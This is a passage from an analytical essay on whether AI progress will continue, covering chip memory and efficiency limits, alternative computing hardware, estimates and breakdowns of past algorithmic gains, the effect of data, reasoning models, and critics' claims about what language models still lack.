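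This particularly affects language models at inference, because they produce text one token at a time and the chip has to read every parameter used for each token. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of four bits each, or 50 gigabytes. A B200 reads 8 terabytes a second from its memory, so it can read the whole model 160 times a second and give a single user at most 160 tokens a second. The arithmetic for this uses less than 0.2 percent of the chip's peak speed. Serving many users together makes better use of the chip, because each parameter it reads is used for all of them, but each user gets a slower answer.

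Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed over the past few chip generations. From the A100 to the B200, peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic rose eightfold, while memory bandwidth rose fourfold. This limits training less than text generation, because in training the chip processes many tokens at once and can reuse each parameter it reads.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so the links between chips also matter. A B200 exchanges data with other chips at 1.8 terabytes a second, less than a quarter of the speed at which it reads its own memory. Nvidia packs 72 of them into one cabinet because fast electrical signals fade within a short length of cable. Its network switches also add up partial results, which halves the traffic. Dally wants to raise the speed for a single user from about 250 tokens a second to between 2,500 and 5,000. This speedup depends on memory bandwidth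 and shorter delays between chips, so extra arithmetic units would do little to achieve it.

### Dettmers against Fu

In December 2025, two researchers who work on making AI run efficiently disagreed in public about how much improvement is left. Tim Dettmers (2025), of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that chips have almost stopped getting better. He is known for methods that run language models on numbers with fewer bits. He says that performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features manufacturers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, faster data transfer within the chip, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Based on his research on number formats, he argues that further changes would only trade memory against speed. He expects improvements in how chips work together in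 a rack or data centre to run out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers's argument about scaling follows from this. While chips improved exponentially, roughly linear growth in spending could pay for the exponentially growing compute that scaling requires. Without better chips, spending has to grow exponentially too, and he expected scaling to continue for only one or perhaps two more years.

Dan Fu of the University of California San Diego, who also leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his case, leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often achieve only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and inference often stays below 10 percent. Developers can also get more from their chips by training with 4-bit numbers. Fu adds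 that current models lag behind the available hardware, because developers trained them on older chips and had not yet made full use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest ones.

Fu's figures imply that perfect use of the hardware would make training five times as fast, and switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic doubles the B200's peak speed. Together, these set a maximum gain of ten times, equal to five to six years of improvement in compute per dollar at 1.5 times a year. The real gain will be smaller because no large training run will reach 100 percent utilization. Software can deliver part of it quickly. Dally reports that Nvidia's programmers made the H100 two and a half to three times as fast on a standard set of tests within six months, starting from a result with very little tuning.

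The low figure for inference supports Dettmers as much as Fu. Dettmers mainly argues that moving data has become the bottleneck, and a chip waiting for data from memory will make poor use of its arithmetic units however good the software is. His claim that chips are near their physical limits is harder to defend, since it would mean that the central estimate of Ho and colleagues is far too high. His engineering claim is stronger. Dally agrees that the easy steps are over, although he still sees room for "a bunch of doublings". Dally has an interest in saying so, but he also knows of features in unreleased Nvidia chips that he cannot discuss and that Dettmers could not have included in his list of exhausted ideas.

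Both men are counting gains that developers can make only once, but they disagree about how many remain. Their views are closer than their titles suggest. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed that AI agents were already useful enough to change how people work, and discussed a shift towards more varied hardware and smaller, specialised models.

### Chips that work differently

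The factor of 200 applies only to conventional chips. Ho and colleagues assume that a chip works digitally, represents information with electric charge, separates memory from logic and loses the energy of each switch as heat. Engineers are working on alternatives to each of these features. Reversible computing, for instance, would recover most of the switching energy, but requires a substantial redesign of the circuits.

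An optical processor multiplies by dimming or shifting a beam of light in proportion to a parameter, and adds by collecting several beams at a detector. In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), Ahmed and colleagues at Lightmatter ran an image classifier, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games on an optical processor, with accuracy close to that of ordinary chips. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Converting signals between light and electricity uses much of the energy, optical components are far larger than transistors, and there is no dense optical memory. Optical links between chips are much closer to wide use than optical arithmetic.

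Analog in-memory computing is meant to reduce the time and energy spent moving data. Each memory cell stores a parameter as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up along a shared wire, so the parameters never have to move. Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM showed accurate speech recognition on such hardware in 2023. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel, also at IBM, and others retrained language models with one to four billion parameters to tolerate the noise of analog cells. The models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit parameters, but the researchers simulated the noise instead of running the models on analog chips. The cells also drift over time and are slow to rewrite, which makes them better suited to inference than to training.

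In a neuromorphic chip, each artificial neuron has its own memory beside it and stays idle until a signal arrives, so the chip uses little energy when few neurons are active. Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics processor for mobile devices and used half the energy. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger, and training methods for networks of this kind lag behind those for ordinary networks.

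Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance at about four degrees above absolute zero, and each switching operation uses around 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes several hundred watts of power, which cancels much of the energy saving. Researchers have built small superconducting processors, but these lack memory dense enough for a large model.

Thermodynamic computing uses the random fluctuations that other designs suppress. Its circuits settle into patterns with chosen probabilities, so they can directly produce the random samples that some image generators need in large numbers. Jelinčič and colleagues at the start-up Extropic estimated in 2025 that their design could match a graphics processor on a simple image test using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. They based the estimate on a model of the hardware, and the test used tiny pictures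 of clothing. Nobody had shown that the advantage carries over to large language models.

Quantum computers are unlikely to train such models soon. Their known large advantages are in problems such as simulating molecules and factoring numbers, while training applies simple arithmetic to enormous amounts of ordinary data. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), Hoefler, Häner and Troyer compared a single conventional chip with an optimistic future quantum computer. They considered the quantum computer promising only for problems with little data and very large speed-ups, because it was so slow to load data and took so much longer for each operation.

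All these technologies also have to compete with algorithms that researchers chose because they run well on Nvidia's chips. When a member of the Singapore audience asked Dally how to break that pattern, he replied, "Why would we want to?" A new kind of chip may therefore need a new kind of model, and a fair comparison would have to allow for the years engineers have spent tuning transformers to existing hardware.

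### A planned breakthrough and the limits of a roadmap

A new chip technology can take decades to reach production, even when its users agree on the goal. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography is an example. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Their most advanced machines in the 2000s used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 nanometres for extreme-ultraviolet light. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented the first images made with extreme-ultraviolet light in 1986. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola formed a consortium to develop the technology with American national laboratories. The consortium presented a full-scale prototype in 2001, and Intel expected production to begin in the mid-2000s. But Samsung began production in late 2018, and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker,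 reached high volumes in 2019.

The main cause of the delay was the light source. Air and glass absorb extreme-ultraviolet light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light, which leaves less than 3 percent after ten mirrors. To produce enough light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. A factory needed a source of about 250 watts to print chips at a worthwhile rate, but the sources in pre-production machines around 2010 produced roughly 10 watts. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines, reached 250 watts in 2017. By then Intel, Samsung and TSMC had bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its research. Engineers also needed better light-sensitive coatings and nearly flawless masks, the plates that carry the pattern.

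Transistors kept shrinking in the meantime because chipmakers found ways to print smaller features with the old light. They put water between the lens and the silicon and printed a single layer in several passes. This was expensive, but it kept chip progress from pausing for the full ten-plus years that the planned technology was delayed.

An industry roadmap works best for steps that engineers already know how to take. It lists what makers of machines, chemicals and design software must have ready and when, so that one missing part does not hold up the others. Ho and colleagues report that the 2022 edition of the international roadmap for chips projects that the spacing of transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. A target date is much less reliable when it depends on an unsolved problem, as the early dates for extreme-ultraviolet lithography did.

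Roadmaps can also be too pessimistic. In the early 2000s, the industry projected that current leaking through idle transistors would become the main use of power by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose raised fin gives much better control of the current. It cut leakage by orders of magnitude, and by 2014 one study put leakage at less than 2 percent of a processor's energy use.

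Manufacturing roadmaps mostly cover transistors and wires, which contributed a factor of 3 to Dally's 5,000. Chip designers contributed a factor of 400 through number formats and matrix instructions. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia article on an earlier talk by Dally, Merritt writes that engineers used to rely on the physics of ever smaller, faster chips, but now have to invent and validate "fresh ingredients" for each new processor.

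## What past algorithmic gains consisted of

Forecasters who extend the trend in algorithmic progress assume that useful ideas will keep arriving at roughly the past rate. This is reasonable if past gains came from hundreds of small improvements, because a few missing ideas would hardly change the total. But if most of the gain came from two or three discoveries, the average rate is a poor guide to the next ten years. For a long time, researchers measured the total gain without knowing which improvements it consisted of.

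### How researchers estimate the total

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95 percent interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the whole period, training became about 22,000 times as efficient.

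Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on knowing how much compute each model's developer used, how well the model performs and when it came out. One method is to pick a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it changes over time. Few models have all three facts on record, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

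The other method is to fit a formula to many models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a simple one:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, and k for how much capability rises with each unit of the natural log of compute. Models trained with the same recipe at different sizes gave a k of 0.168, and b rose by about 0.297 a year. Getting the same yearly improvement from compute alone would require multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year. But k differed so much between three families of models that estimates of this yearly reduction ranged from none to fiftyfold.

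The 2024 study's estimate may also be systematically biased, because its fitted formula assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the formula cannot separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

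In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho found that published estimates of algorithmic gains, including their error ranges, run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Compounded over five years, that interval runs from 32-fold to more than 300 million-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year.

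Ho also noticed that his best guess, a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, is hard to reconcile with how the models were designed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so that rate implies it was about a million times as efficient. But the two designs are broadly similar. DeepSeek-V3 has mixture-of-experts and newer versions of several components, and it is hard to see how those could account for a gain that large.

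### Many small changes and one large one

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each algorithmic change contributed to the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, in which they replaced one part with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

| Newer part | Older part | Compute-equivalent gain |
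|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before a layer's main computation | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to normalise | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of adjustments | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

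Even these modest figures overstate the combined gain. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, gives 21.7, but the researchers found a gain of only 7.9 when they compared a modern transformer directly with an LSTM. They suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts no longer fit it, so swapping in one old part at a time exaggerates the value of each new part.

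Three further changes were hard to test on small models. Mixture-of-experts gave a twofold gain, and earlier studies estimate a gain of up to threefold from better datasets and about 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers trained models of different sizes. They subtracted the error that no model can avoid and fitted power laws to the rest, which fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. If the transformer gets ten times more compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times more, to match that improvement. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute.

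This is why the measured advantage rose from about 8 at the error a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP to 29 at the error it reaches with about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26. Reversing four later refinements to the transformer barely changed the rate at which its error fell, so those refinements are worth about as much to a large developer as to a small one.

The other gain that grows with scale is the Chinchilla correction, which replaced Kaplan's recommended balance of parameters and text with the one from Hoffmann and colleagues. Kaplan's recommendation was close to optimal at the sizes he tested, so following it wasted little compute at first. Above about 10²³ FLOP, the waste grows roughly with the square root of compute. Gundlach and colleagues had to calculate this gain from the formulas, because few developers have disclosed which recommendation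 they followed.

By 2023, the typical notable model used about 1.3×10²² FLOP. At that scale, the estimated gains are 352-fold from the move to the transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6-fold from all other changes, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add up, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two changes whose gains depend on scale, together account for 88 percent.

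### How far to trust the breakdown

Gundlach and colleagues have already revised their total once. Their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave it as 6,930, about twice the current figure of 3,360. The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain. The yearly rates are closer. Over eleven years, 3,360 works out to a factor of 2.1 a year and 22,000 to a factor of 2.5.

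The main weakness is how far the results were extrapolated. The researchers trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²², about five orders of magnitude further, which Ho calls "heroically extrapolating". Over that distance, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still supplied most of the gain in every case, so the finding that a few changes dominate is much more secure than any estimate of their size.

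The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly as models are scaled up. Gundlach and colleagues did tune the learning rate separately for each design and checked that a second layer made their LSTM worse. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale, although other studies found that changing the architecture made little difference to the rate of improvement.

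Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion would be stronger if they had not treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites later studies in which this gain also grows with compute. One study estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the size is uncertain, but both estimates are well above twofold.

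*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a statistical analysis of released models. It attributes the improvement of the best models mostly to training compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold over the sample. Better methods, whether shared across the field or private to one company, mattered much more in making small models capable.

### What the trend measures

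Measured algorithmic progress can continue for years after people stop having new ideas if the value of an old idea grows with compute. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer design every year, with more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of two, because they assume that mixture-of-experts gives the same gain at every scale. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with the transformer shows that the developer has found nothing new.

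Using figures from the paper's first version, Forethought estimated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 for developers who kept pace with the growth in compute, but only 155-fold for someone who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the revised paper suggests a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

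For text prediction up to 2023, the gains came mainly from one large discovery (the transformer), one correction that became valuable at scale, and a collection of refinements that together were worth less than a factor of three. The total gain rose smoothly because compute did. Extending the trend at its past rate means assuming either that compute will keep growing or that someone will find another change as valuable as the transformer. The same dependence on compute could limit automated research.

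Small trials understate the benefit of methods whose advantage grows with scale, as they would have for the transformer, and a method that wins at large scale could even lose in a small test. Forethought is more hopeful because, as ordinary experiments get larger, the advantages of good methods become more obvious and researchers need less skill to notice them. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

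### Better data as a rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments could not detect gains from better text. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement left after subtracting the effect of compute, because most of it comes from data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter the pages heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate text for the tasks they care about.

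Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows how large such gains can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance while using about 3 percent of the training compute, though this figure leaves out the compute spent on BERT. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it is weaker evidence of how efficiently a developer can reach a new level. Ho considers data an important part of the explanation but is not sure that it accounts for everything, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

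Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data and better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain, measured by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

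These two gains overlap, as the refinements did in the ablations. Multiplying them gives 44 times, but Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. This is far below the 729 times that a gain of three times a year would have given. Patel and Han expect that some of the missing gain appears only at larger scale.

Their result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. Their comparison starts in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM, so it leaves out the largest algorithmic gain. It also measures benchmark scores, which rise when training text is chosen to suit the kinds of questions in the benchmarks. Both studies found that changes to the model since the transformer have improved efficiency relatively little, at least at the small scales they tested.

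The 12-fold gain may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal. A large model can absorb far more, and strict filtering leaves too little text to train it without many repetitions. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until not filtering at all worked best. Gains from better filtering are also limited because most of the newer collections are selected from the same archive of web pages. Future gains from data would have to come increasingly from human experts and from text written by models, neither of which Patel and Han tested.

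Patel and Han also warn that a small measured gain is not a reason to dismiss work on model design. Much of that work keeps training from breaking down as models and clusters of chips grow. A design change of this kind may save no compute in a small experiment and still be necessary for a large training run.

### Byrnes's inventory

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a later paradigm to replace language models, tried to sort all of these gains into five categories in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He says he has never trained a language model and that he wrote the essay quickly.

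- Changes to the core learning method include the transformer, followed by probably less than another tenfold gain since 2018. That is about 30 percent a year.
- Some changes let models work with much longer texts. Byrnes considers them very important but cannot put a figure on them.
- Optimisations fit the software to particular chips. They take constant work, but they have a ceiling, because a chip cannot run at more than 100 percent of its peak speed.
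- Better data includes expert examples and distillation.
- Other changes gave models new abilities, and a measure of efficiency does not capture them well. Training by human feedback, long reasoning and the use of tools belong here.

Byrnes checked this against the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, which OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, reached the same performance for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they only show that his account is possible. But removing the hardware factor from the total still leaves a hundredfold gain in seven years, or just under a doubling each year. That is slow compared with the published estimates, as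 we would expect if much of the progress is available only at large scale.

Byrnes's account conflicts with Amodei's January 2025 essay. Amodei wrote that every frontier company steadily makes discoveries, many of them equivalent to having about 1.2 times the compute, some to 2 times and an occasional one to 10 times. He guessed that together they brought a fourfold gain a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60 to 40 percent, and its engineers bring it back to 60. Amodei might count this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although utilisation has only returned to its earlier level and the additional chips are already counted as compute.

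That may explain some of the difference, but Amodei has seen unpublished methods that Byrnes has not. The public experiments also leave out post-training. Ho's review lists an estimate that a post-training technique usually improves performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more compute would. If several of these techniques are independent, recent progress may have involved more medium-sized discoveries than the history of pretraining suggests. Companies publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to check this.

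### Reasoning models and the acceleration of 2024

Reasoning models are a recent test of whether one new method can change the overall trend. Ho and Berg estimated that the method improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. If it drove progress by itself, measures of ability should have started rising faster around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview.

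Two measures of AI capability began rising faster in 2024, but in different months. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's time horizon began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. The October date fits well with the release of o1-preview in September 2024, but the April date is five months before that release.

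Epoch AI has nonetheless linked the change to reasoning models. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, "seemingly driven by reasoning models". A later Epoch AI analysis finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

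The figure of 6 points combines a slow period and a faster one for the models without reasoning. Their best score rose only from 126.2 in March 2023, with GPT-4, to 127.6 in April 2024. It then reached 137.6 by February 2025, a rate of about 11 points a year. Reasoning training cannot directly explain that rise, and part of it came before o1-preview. Better data or more post-training of other kinds could explain it. Alternatively, the year after GPT-4 may have been unusually slow, making normal progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

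The April date is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the original GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130, so the data cannot show precisely when scores began to climb faster. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that its method for detecting accelerations looks for a single break, while a real acceleration may be gradual. A sudden jump in September can also pull the break to an earlier month if the fitted line has to be continuous.

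The top score on the index jumped when OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview. o1-mini scored 136.6, while the best earlier model had scored 130. At the previous rate of 8 points a year, that is about ten months of progress in one day. Reasoning training therefore probably contributed a lot on its own, but developers were also improving their data and spending more on reinforcement learning in the same months, and the index cannot separate these causes.

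## Abilities that current methods are said to lack

Test scores can rise quickly for years while a model still lacks something that AGI requires. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats his argument, which he has made since 2022, that scaling will not lead to AGI and that researchers need new architectures. According to his transcript of a talk from early 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bet that there is "another new architecture to find", as big an advance on the transformer as the transformer was on the LSTM. The quotation does not fully support Marcus's headline, because Altman said only that such an architecture probably exists and that he would look for it. He could believe that and still expect current methods to reach AGI, only later.

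Other well-known researchers have stated clearer positions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is quoted in *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a set of short quotations on the website of the mathematician John D. Cook. In November 2025 he asked whether a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and answered, "I don't think that's true." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI may need one or two big innovations, and said in December 2025 that his company divides its effort about equally between scaling and innovation. Amodei was more confident in existing methods. In November 2024 he said that anyone who judged roughly from the rate of improvement would expect to get there by 2026 or 2027.

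General claims that current AI methods are inadequate are hard to test. They are easier to assess when someone names the missing ability and explains why current methods cannot supply it.

### Learning after release

Developers freeze a model's parameters before release, so using the model doesn't change them. One technical reason is that a network stores many skills in the same parameters, and training it only on new material tends to overwrite the old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. During a conversation the model can still use whatever is in its context window, the text it can read at once. But the window has a fixed size, and its contents don't carry over to the next conversation.

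Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 and founded the start-up AMI Labs. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists the lack of lasting memory among his objections to language models, and AMI promises systems with such memory. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model learns to imitate what people have written and gets no feedback on whether its expectations about events were correct, so it has nothing to learn from once it is in use. Supporters of scaling like to cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), and he accepts the use of large amounts of compute but objects to using it for imitation.

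Developers reply that memory outside the parameters can serve much of the same purpose. OpenAI tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The official test discarded the reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company left the model's parameters unchanged, but kept its reasoning from one move to the next and had it summarise older material when it ran out of room. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test.

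This counts against the strong claim that a frozen model cannot learn on the job, at least for jobs that last as long as a game. It is much weaker evidence about a job that lasts a year, because a summary keeps only what seemed important at the time, and some skills are hard to write down as notes.

### Learning from few examples

A child hears something like 100 million words by the early teens. Chinchilla, a small model by present standards, trained on about ten thousand times as much text. It needed so much because each example shifts the parameters only slightly, so a pattern has to recur many times before the network learns it. In his November 2025 interview, Sutskever said the most fundamental problem is that models generalise worse than people. LeCun's usual example is driving. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports him telling an audience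 in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because a teenage driver has already spent about sixteen years watching things move, with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model has to get the equivalent of both from pretraining. A fairer measure is how many examples a trained model needs to learn a new task, and models now do well on it. Each puzzle in the first version of ARC-AGI supplies only a handful of examples, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves 97.5 percent of the puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

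François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation accept that reasoning models have some of this ability, but think it is narrow. They write in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that such models can automate a field if the underlying model already knows the field well and its answers can be checked exactly. Programming meets both conditions. Elsewhere, developers have to collect the knowledge and build the checks, which is expensive. Chollet and his colleagues say that human reasoning, by contrast, is not limited by domain knowledge. They overstate the contrast, since people also solve a logic problem more easily in a familiar setting. But their account explains why models can prove new theorems and still need a large investment before they can do an ordinary office job.

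### Predicting the physical world

LeCun thinks language is easier for AI to model than the physical world. He set out the argument and an accompanying design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and repeated the argument in a 2026 interview summarised in Chinese in 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*. Text uses a limited set of symbols, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next one. A camera image is continuous and has millions of values, and nobody can list all the images that might come next. If someone pushes an open bottle of water, a person knows that it may fall over but cannot say in which direction, let alone predict each reflection on the glass. A model that has to predict every pixel wastes most of its resources on such details.

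LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder f turns each observation into a short list of numbers. A predictor g takes the numbers for the present observation x and an action a, and estimates the numbers for the next observation y. Training reduces the error

‖ g(f(x), a) − f(y) ‖²

Because the system compares lists of numbers instead of images, the encoder can drop whatever is unpredictable. But it could also produce the same list for every input, which would bring the error to zero without the encoder learning anything. Designers therefore have to add something to the training to prevent this collapse, and that addition made early versions hard to train. A system with a good predictor could plan by simulating sequences of actions and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome.

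As evidence that language models lack such a predictor, LeCun cites their answers when asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many answered yes because it is close, even though the car has to get there too. But developers can train models to avoid such an error, and Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that predicting text well already requires considerable knowledge of the world.

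Robotics provides better evidence for LeCun's view. Some developers have extended language models into vision-language-action models, which control robots directly, and LeCun says this approach has basically failed. VLATest, a 2025 study, found that changes in lighting or camera angle sharply cut the success rates of seven such models. These models also need new demonstrations for almost every new task. These weaknesses may reflect a shortage of data as much as a flaw in the method, since the web has trillions of words but very few recordings of robot arms at work. If data is the problem, robot models should improve steadily as companies collect more of it, as language models did.

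### Forming new concepts

The words in a text already divide the world into concepts, so a model trained on text learns useful categories that people developed over thousands of years. Critics doubt that it can form new ones when the old ones do not fit. Goertzel told Musser in September 2026 that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

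The best evidence for this doubt comes from ARC Prize's May 2026 *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Researchers at the foundation reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing its games, using AI tools for the first pass and checking the findings by hand. Both models scored below 1 percent. They usually noticed what a button did but failed to infer a rule from it. Opus 4.7, for instance, worked out by its sixth move that one button turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never concluded that it should turn the bucket and then dip it to copy the target picture. Both models also kept mistaking unfamiliar games for famous ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. Opus 4.7 sometimes finished a level with a false theory of the game, then applied that theory to the next level and failed.

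Four months later, Astra did what those models could not. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot form new concepts at all. But each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, so the player never has to find objects in a noisy picture. Forming concepts from raw sensory data is still mostly untested in these models.

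### Staying reliable over long tasks

LeCun has also argued for years that language models' errors compound. If each step has a probability e of a mistake that spoils the result, the chance of finishing n steps correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. At a 1 percent error rate, a model would complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. A model that corrects nine out of ten mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1 percent and finishes the same task 37 percent of the time. If it corrects 99 out of 100, it finishes 90 percent of the time. The formula also limits task length only if e stays fixed. Halving e doubles the length of task that a model completes half the time, and METR's time horizon has doubled many times since 2019.

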